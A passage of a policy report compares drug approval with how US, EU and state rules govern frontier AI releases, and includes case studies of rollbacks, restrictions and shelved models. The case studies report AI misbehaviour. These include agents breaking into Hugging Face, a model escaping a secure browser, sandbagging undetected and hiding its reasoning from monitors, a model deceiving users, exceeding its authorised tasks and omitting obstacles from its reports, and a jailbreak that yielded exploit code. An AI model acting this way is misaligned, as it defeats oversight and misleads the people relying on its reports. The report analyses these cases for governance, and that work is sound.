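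In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports generally described them as a period before public release. In a staged release, those partners may have the model for weeks before the public does, so officials could learn of a problem well before general release. However, the order gives officials no power to act on what they find. It has no provision for a model that does badly, and it keeps the clause against mandatory licensing.

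### Who tests American models

Under the order, several agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Sacks said officials had agreed to include only models with a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and to leave out routine new versions. The order doesn't contain that limit, so the models it covers depend on where officials set the threshold, which the public cannot see.

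This examination is much narrower than the one a drug gets. The benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. They measure danger without weighing it against benefit. They also have no pass mark, because the threshold determines only which models the government looks at, not which ones a company may sell.

The accompanying framework may fill some of these gaps, but outsiders cannot tell. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials finished it by their 1 August deadline and arranged to discuss it with industry. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News'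 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The 1962 drug law, by contrast, publicly defined the evidence a company needed, so critics of the Aduhelm approval could compare the FDA's decision with the standard the agency was supposed to apply.

The United States also has a civilian tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. According to Görgen, CAISI had nominally carried out 40 pre-deployment evaluations. It announced the three newer agreements on 5 May and deleted the details from its website within days, while the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies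 argued over who should control testing.

Görgen considers the NSA the wrong reviewer. The FDA takes public comments on its rules, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court, whereas intelligence agencies keep such work secret by default. The NSA also exists to protect the United States, so it has little reason to consider users in São Paulo or Lagos. But Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the agencies not to have early access. Some secrecy is justified, because a published hacking test could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. Even so, the government could keep its test questions secret and publish the procedure.

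Several people who want more testing were relieved that the order avoided licensing. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CyberScoop that a mandatory licence would have had "deeply concerning implications". He also warned that the administration could use the order to punish companies for political reasons, and Senator Mark Warner planned to watch for this too. Drug companies have some protection against such treatment because the FDA must explain a refusal in writing and the company can ask for a hearing. An AI developer in a dispute with officials over a secret, informal process has no comparable procedure.

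### The White House accord

On 3 July Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI." He objected to a central agency that would require developers to hire "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

The administration turned to promises from the companies instead. On 29 September Trump and executives from six leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to adopt:

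- Controls during training and deployment that watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and prevent models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor that also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from both.

The auditor in the third layer resembles the drug model's independent reviewer. But an FDA reviewer decides whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks, while the accord's auditor assesses whether the company's controls are operating properly. The company could therefore pass the audit with a model that nobody outside the company would have approved.

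The accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees another problem with the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A regulator that set the standards itself would largely avoid this problem.

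### Incident reports and export controls

Unlike drug companies, AI developers have no general duty under US federal law to report harms after release, but the administration has begun working on one. On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

The task force soon announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. The next day, the NSA and two other agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton's group was still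 considering in mid-October whether to make reporting mandatory. Its recommendations are due within 120 days of its creation, by the beginning of February 2027. Until Congress or an agency creates a legal duty to report, a developer that doesn't disclose an incident mainly risks legal action under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

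The government has shown that it can get a model out of use, though it used a law written for another purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including those it employed, and responded by disabling both models for its customers (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The controls lasted 18 days, whereas the FDA took 30 months to withdraw Makena after proposing to do so.

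Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, four weeks after the president signed an order disclaiming any authority to require such approval. Under the terms of Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The FDA also attaches duties to its approvals, but under published rules that apply to every company, while Anthropic's duties were negotiated and bind only Anthropic.

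Export controls are a poor substitute for the power to withdraw a model from the market. They restrict what foreigners may receive, so in principle a company that could reliably tell American users from foreign ones could keep serving the Americans. The government also settled the matter with Anthropic without disclosing the risks they had addressed, so other developers learned little about what could lead to the same treatment of their own models.

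### Bills before Congress

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models for review before release and again after substantial changes. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model.

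If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead, as a drug company could under the 1938 law. The rule protects developers from an agency that is slow or short of staff, but it also means that a model could go on sale untested because the NSA was busy testing others.

Anthropic has drafted an AI safety bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. An evaluator who found certain kinds of imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. To stop a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would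 also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

This would give the government a clear power to remove models, but it would reverse the burden of proof that drug companies bear. The government would have to prove a model was dangerous, both before and after release. That may be difficult when it matters most, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

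Lawmakers are also reworking an earlier bill, the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects this division to make the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain. None of these bills had become law at the start of December.

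### What the EU requires before release

The EU approves medicines before sale, but a company needs no approval to put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places duties on a model's "provider", the company that develops it and brings it to market. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*, and the European Commission can add others. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before the model is finished.

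The provider of such a model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Act states these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it meets the law's requirements in another adequate way.

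A company that follows the code's chapter on safety and security goes through these steps:

1. It writes a framework explaining how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept.
2. It examines each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.
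3. It brings in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.
4. It sends the AI Office a Model Report containing the results and its reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable.

The Model Report resembles a drug application, but the company can release the model once it has sent the report, without waiting for a reply. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. Officials may therefore receive the complete evidence when the public is already using the model.

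The code also weakens its standard of evidence by letting each company decide how much risk is too much, although it specifies what the company must investigate and how carefully. A drug company may propose how to measure success, but the FDA can reject the proposal. An EU official who disagrees with an AI developer's risk limit would have to argue that the developer had broken the law.

### What the EU can do after release

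The duties continue once the model is on the market. Under the code, a company monitors how its model behaves in use and updates the Model Report, at least every six months for its most capable models. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the code gives deadlines for the first report:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
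| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Incident reporting is the closest counterpart to pharmacovigilance in European or American AI rules, but the reports come mainly from the company. A drug regulator also hears directly from doctors and patients, and it can search health records itself. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research organisation GovAI, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation. GovAI adds that the public has learned of recent incidents from researchers, government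 testers and the companies involved, not through mandatory reporting.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself through the developer's interface or source code, and appoint independent experts. It can require a provider to comply with the law, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Now Institute has warned that rich companies can treat fines as an ordinary expense, so the power to restrict or remove a model is probably the stronger threat.

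The EU has the legal power to remove an AI model from the market, much as the FDA can withdraw a drug. Like the FDA, it would have to build its case while the product stays in use, but it would lack the evidence that an approval process collects beforehand. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some older models may lack full documentation until then.

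### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have adopted weaker versions of the same parts, mainly disclosure and surveillance, but none makes developers wait for approval. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a report on it that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Laws signed in October add a process for validating AI auditors. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar disclosure duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois comes closest to independent review, since its law requires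 safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring.

How much these laws reveal will depend on which incidents they cover. GovAI notes that, according to California officials, the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it can miss a serious warning that hurt nobody. Drug regulators collect many reports of minor or doubtful reactions because a pattern may emerge from them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California applies its law will influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

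The table compares US drug law with the AI rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Part of the drug model | US drugs | US federal AI rules | EU AI rules | California, New York, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate before release | Yes, FDA approval | No, voluntary early access for up to 30 days | No, notification and a report | No, published disclosures |
| Standard of evidence | Substantial evidence from well-controlled studies | Classified hacking benchmarks with no pass mark | Required tests and risk assessment, but developers set the limit | Developers follow their own published frameworks |
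| Independent reviewer | FDA staff and outside advisers | NSA and CAISI by agreement, auditors under the accord | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions; the Commission can also test | Audits in Illinois, auditor validation in California |
| Duties after release | Reports of side effects, required studies | Voluntary, with mandatory reporting under consideration | Monitoring and serious-incident reports | Incident reports, from January 2027 in New York |
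| Power to remove | Yes, after notice and a chance to respond | No dedicated power, export controls used once | Yes, since August 2026 | No dedicated power |

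## What have AI releases, restrictions and withdrawals shown so far?

No regulator approves frontier models before release, so the best evidence on whether conditional approval could work for them comes mostly from developers' own decisions. In the cases below, somebody noticed a problem and acted on it, so we cannot use these cases to estimate how often a harmful release goes unnoticed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

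GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week in spring 2025. On 24 April OpenAI began releasing an updated version of the model that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they proposed, a fault known as sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. The company has a model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model towards the answers that score best. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and brought in more recent data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

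OpenAI's review before release had four main parts:

| Test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
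| A/B test, which compares two versions on real users | Thumbs-up ratings, preferences and patterns of use | The small group of users seemed to like it |

None of these tests tracked sycophancy, although Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models had a whole section against it. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on its models, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers had doubts, mostly about tone and style, but OpenAI launched the update because the metrics were good. It later said this was "the wrong call".

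Users quickly noticed that ChatGPT was praising virtually any idea, including delusions and destructive plans, and their reports were widespread (VentureBeat, 2025). In one case recounted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger pangs, and ChatGPT supplied them.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

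OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings much as drug companies use surrogate endpoints. A rating stands in for whether a conversation helped the user, as tumour shrinkage stands in for longer life, and both can be measured long before the outcome itself. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It had also trained the update partly on the same kind of rating that it then used in the A/B test, so users were likely to rate the new model well whether or not it served them better. A larger A/B test would not have helped, because more users would probably have given the same misleading ratings. This differs from the problem behind the rule of three, where a trial measures the right thing in too few people.

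OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even if the A/B test went well.
- A test for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- The company would announce even minor updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

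The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a system failure (Willison, 2025). Outsiders had little information beyond these explanations. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its system prompt before and after the rollback, and compared the two versions. Nobody outside OpenAI could force it to release the test results or keep its promises.

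### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company said AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. It gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them.

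On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two reasons: the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, an attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. These reasons are evidence of benefit and a good argument for giving the model to more defenders, but they do not show that attackers would not get hold of it. Anthropic required new partners to meet its security standards, but it did not say what finding would have stopped the expansion.

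On 2 June, Anthropic said that general release would require "highly robust safeguards" against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It set no date and named no test that the safeguards had to pass, so readers could not tell whether general release was a week or a year away. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It had the same underlying system as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but its safeguards were strict enough to block a good deal of legitimate security work as well as attacks. Anthropic says it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

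Anthropic has kept this division between the two models. When it released version 5.2 on 9 November, anyone could use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research had to apply for Mythos, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*. On 30 November Anthropic announced access for verified government security teams in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). This resembles the restricted programme under which the FDA approved thalidomide in 1998, except that Anthropic rather than a regulator sets the terms.

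Some observers suspected that the restriction was partly publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared it with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2, a text generator, while advertising its dangers. People later adjusted to much more capable models. The flaws that partners found make the danger of Mythos easier to believe, although the count of 10,000 flaws comes from Anthropic. The restriction may not be useful for long, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

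### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take it offline for 18 days.

Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways to get round Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. They worded requests in a way that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

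After learning of Amazon's report, the government sent its directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive did not give specific details of the security concern. The controls applied to foreigners, whom Anthropic could not identify in real time, so the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone late that night.

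Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. These results need independent confirmation because Anthropic wanted to make its product available again, but they are specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report to check.

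The company secured the model's return by adding a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment covered the old safeguards too, it is as much an argument against the suspension as for the return.

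The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, a share of its computing power for tests, and staff to work alongside their evaluators.

The new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one. Anthropic had set its classifiers to stop many requests that were probably innocent, so that a minor jailbreak would usually reach only low-risk material. A government that demands a stricter setting causes more of ordinary users' harmless requests to be blocked. Drug regulators face a similar trade-off between approving useless drugs and rejecting useful ones.

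Nobody had agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak must be to justify taking a model offline. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does an attacker need to use it?
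- How easily can someone find out about it?

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first question. Anthropic warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because no known safeguard is perfect. But it does want a law that lets the government block unsafe models through a transparent process. The FDA can choose among a label change, a boxed warning and withdrawal, but in this case the government's first measure took the model away from everyone.

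Officials also used informal pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had a "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's Preparedness Framework. It delayed parts of the work while it strengthened its protections. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, which means that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. In one assessment, Astra broke out of a secure browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

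Under the framework, OpenAI could release such a model only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI wrote that condition and judged that Astra met it. It published some of its evidence:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks, with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding computer systems. Sol tried to in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

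A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but the model still fails to refuse 8.5% of the time. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and this calculation covers only the model's own refusals, while OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors accounts for suspicious activity.

The results on cheating are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told Astra to do badly in an evaluation, it could do so without being detected. OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol overall, but good test results are weaker evidence when a model can hide what it is doing.

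OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A release stage that lasts only days can expose an obvious fault, as the GPT-4o rollout did, but not one that takes months to develop.

OpenAI was more cautious with the hacking functions. At launch, Astra would help with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers would get the advanced functions first and other vetted defenders later, but OpenAI gave no date or measure of success for the wider release. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for finding and exploiting flaws, to a few vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI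 launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that other approved customers would get it "over the coming weeks".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, includes evaluations by two outside organisations, the UK AISI and Apollo Research. However, OpenAI decided whether to release the model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

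On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Internal tests had found the model more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, because it did not always report its actions accurately. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

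Jain said that users want a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, but that such a model may also ignore limits on what it is allowed to do. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than its predecessor but sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns the day before its annual developer conference, while it was competing with Anthropic for business customers. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on its own safety tests at a commercial cost. But outsiders could not see how far the model had fallen short. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* noted that the original Wall Street Journal report had not named the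 two evaluations in which the model did worse.

That omission makes it harder to judge OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November, 50 days after the decision to shelve GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model reported its work to users. The fault in GPT-6.2 may be much milder, but nobody can confirm that without the results for GPT-6.1.

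The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The blogger praised OpenAI for reporting the problems plainly, but expected tests to become more misleading over time, so that later models with similar scores would be less safe.

Testing by an outside organisation, SecureBio, led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received the model on 26 October to test whether it would help with biological misuse. With OpenAI's separate classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of protection. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before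 the launch. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would begin evaluating its models and safeguards from inside the company.

### Who sets the conditions?

The table compares the five decisions on the points that matter most in conditional drug approval.

| Decision | Who made it | Evidence needed for the next stage | Date for that evidence | Could outsiders check? |
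|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling back GPT-4o | OpenAI | Signs from users that the update was harmful | None | Users saw the behaviour but not the tests |
| Widening access to Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Security requirements for partners, and undefined "robust" safeguards for general release | None | Partners could use the model, but the public could not |
| Restoring Fable 5 | Commerce Department | A fix for the jailbreak, settled in private talks | None | CAISI tested the safeguards |
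| Releasing GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Safeguards that OpenAI considered sufficient | None for the advanced hacking functions | UK AISI and Apollo tested parts of it |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI's own standards for honesty and staying within limits | None | No published results to check |

Hosted models, which run on computers the developer controls, are far easier to withdraw than a drug such as Makena. OpenAI took about a day to replace GPT-4o worldwide, and Anthropic switched off two models in an evening. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop its research models' output within 35 seconds, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

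Fast withdrawal makes early release less risky, but someone still has to decide to withdraw the model. Most of the delay in withdrawing Vioxx came from arguments over the evidence, whereas the fault in GPT-4o was obvious to users within a weekend. If a model gradually made people more dependent on it, the evidence could be as disputed as the early heart data on Vioxx, and the developer would be earning money from the model while the dispute continued.

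Staged release can give AI developers an incentive like the one the EMA's adaptive pathways pilot was meant to give drug companies. Anthropic and OpenAI first released their strongest hacking tools to few users, so they had a reason to improve their safeguards to reach more. In the pilot, however, regulators would have judged whether the evidence justified a larger market. A developer that judges its own evidence can also reach more users by lowering its standard.

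Accelerated drug approvals come with agreed deadlines for further trials, so outsiders can count how many are overdue. Outsiders can't tell whether the missing evidence for Mythos Preview or Astra is late, because neither developer gave a date for it.

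## Where does an AI model differ from a drug in ways that matter?

Even if a regulator set conditions for releasing a model, with deadlines for the missing evidence, it would be judging a product unlike a drug. Some of the differences make approval before release less effective, and others make surveillance afterwards less effective. A few make surveillance easier than it has ever been for medicines.

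### The product changes after review

A tablet sold ten years after approval contains the same compound that patients took in the trials, but a hosted AI model can change overnight. Its behaviour can change when the developer retrains it, rewrites its standing instructions, adjusts its safeguards or connects it to new tools such as a web browser. New versions also come quickly. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to its first customers on 3 September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. If each version had needed the FDA's six-month priority review, OpenAI would have finished the second before the agency had decided on the first.

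The FDA already has to regulate changes to AI in medical devices, such as software that looks for signs of disease in scans. It had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Device law assumes that a product will stay largely the same after review, so changes often require a new submission. European rules have a similar effect. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers there often sell a frozen version of their AI to avoid the cost of reassessment. But a frozen model can lose accuracy as patients and medical practice change, so forbidding updates isn't safe either.

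The FDA handles later changes to a device by approving a plan for them, called a "predetermined change control plan", along with the device itself. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency asks the manufacturer to describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible effects. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, the manufacturer can then make those changes without a further application if the device remains safe and effective. Congress passed that law in 2022, two years after the FDA began accepting such plans.

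Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, shows how a plan for updates works. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update that the FDA had provided for when it first authorised the device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it rules out). The final test used data from patients whose records had not been used in the retraining, and the plan required a check that the software did not perform meaningfully worse than before for any subgroup. Because the targets were fixed in advance, the company could not choose easier ones after seeing the results.

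A regulator could approve a similar plan for a frontier model. Routine updates would go ahead if they passed the same tests as the previous version, and larger changes would go back for review. Such a plan is the best reply to the complaint that approval is too slow for software, but it works only for changes a developer can foresee. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device manufacturer Philips, point out that change plans do not cover systems that keep learning from new data. The changes must also keep a device within its intended use, according to RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*. But frontier developers usually want each version to do things the last one could not.

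A change plan also misses any problem that its tests don't measure. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to roll back in 2025 did well on the company's tests because none of them measured flattery, so it would have passed under a change plan built on those tests. Frequent updates therefore weaken approval before release. They weaken later surveillance less, as long as the developer records which version produced each answer.

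### When another company updates the model

A company that makes a medical chatbot with generative AI often builds it on a foundation model that someone else owns. If the owner updates that model, the chatbot may behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on this and other problems in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options for handling a change, from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to prior FDA permission. The agency also asks how a device maker would learn that the underlying model had changed. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites the firm's 2024 suggestion to rerun a performance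 test every night.

Another idea is a confidential "master file". The foundation model's developer would tell the FDA about the model's training data, its known weaknesses and how updates will be announced. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A small device maker has little power to demand more from a large AI company.

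The FDA's most important question is whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, strongly favours this. It argues that a premarket study tests only one version on one group of patients, months before launch, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

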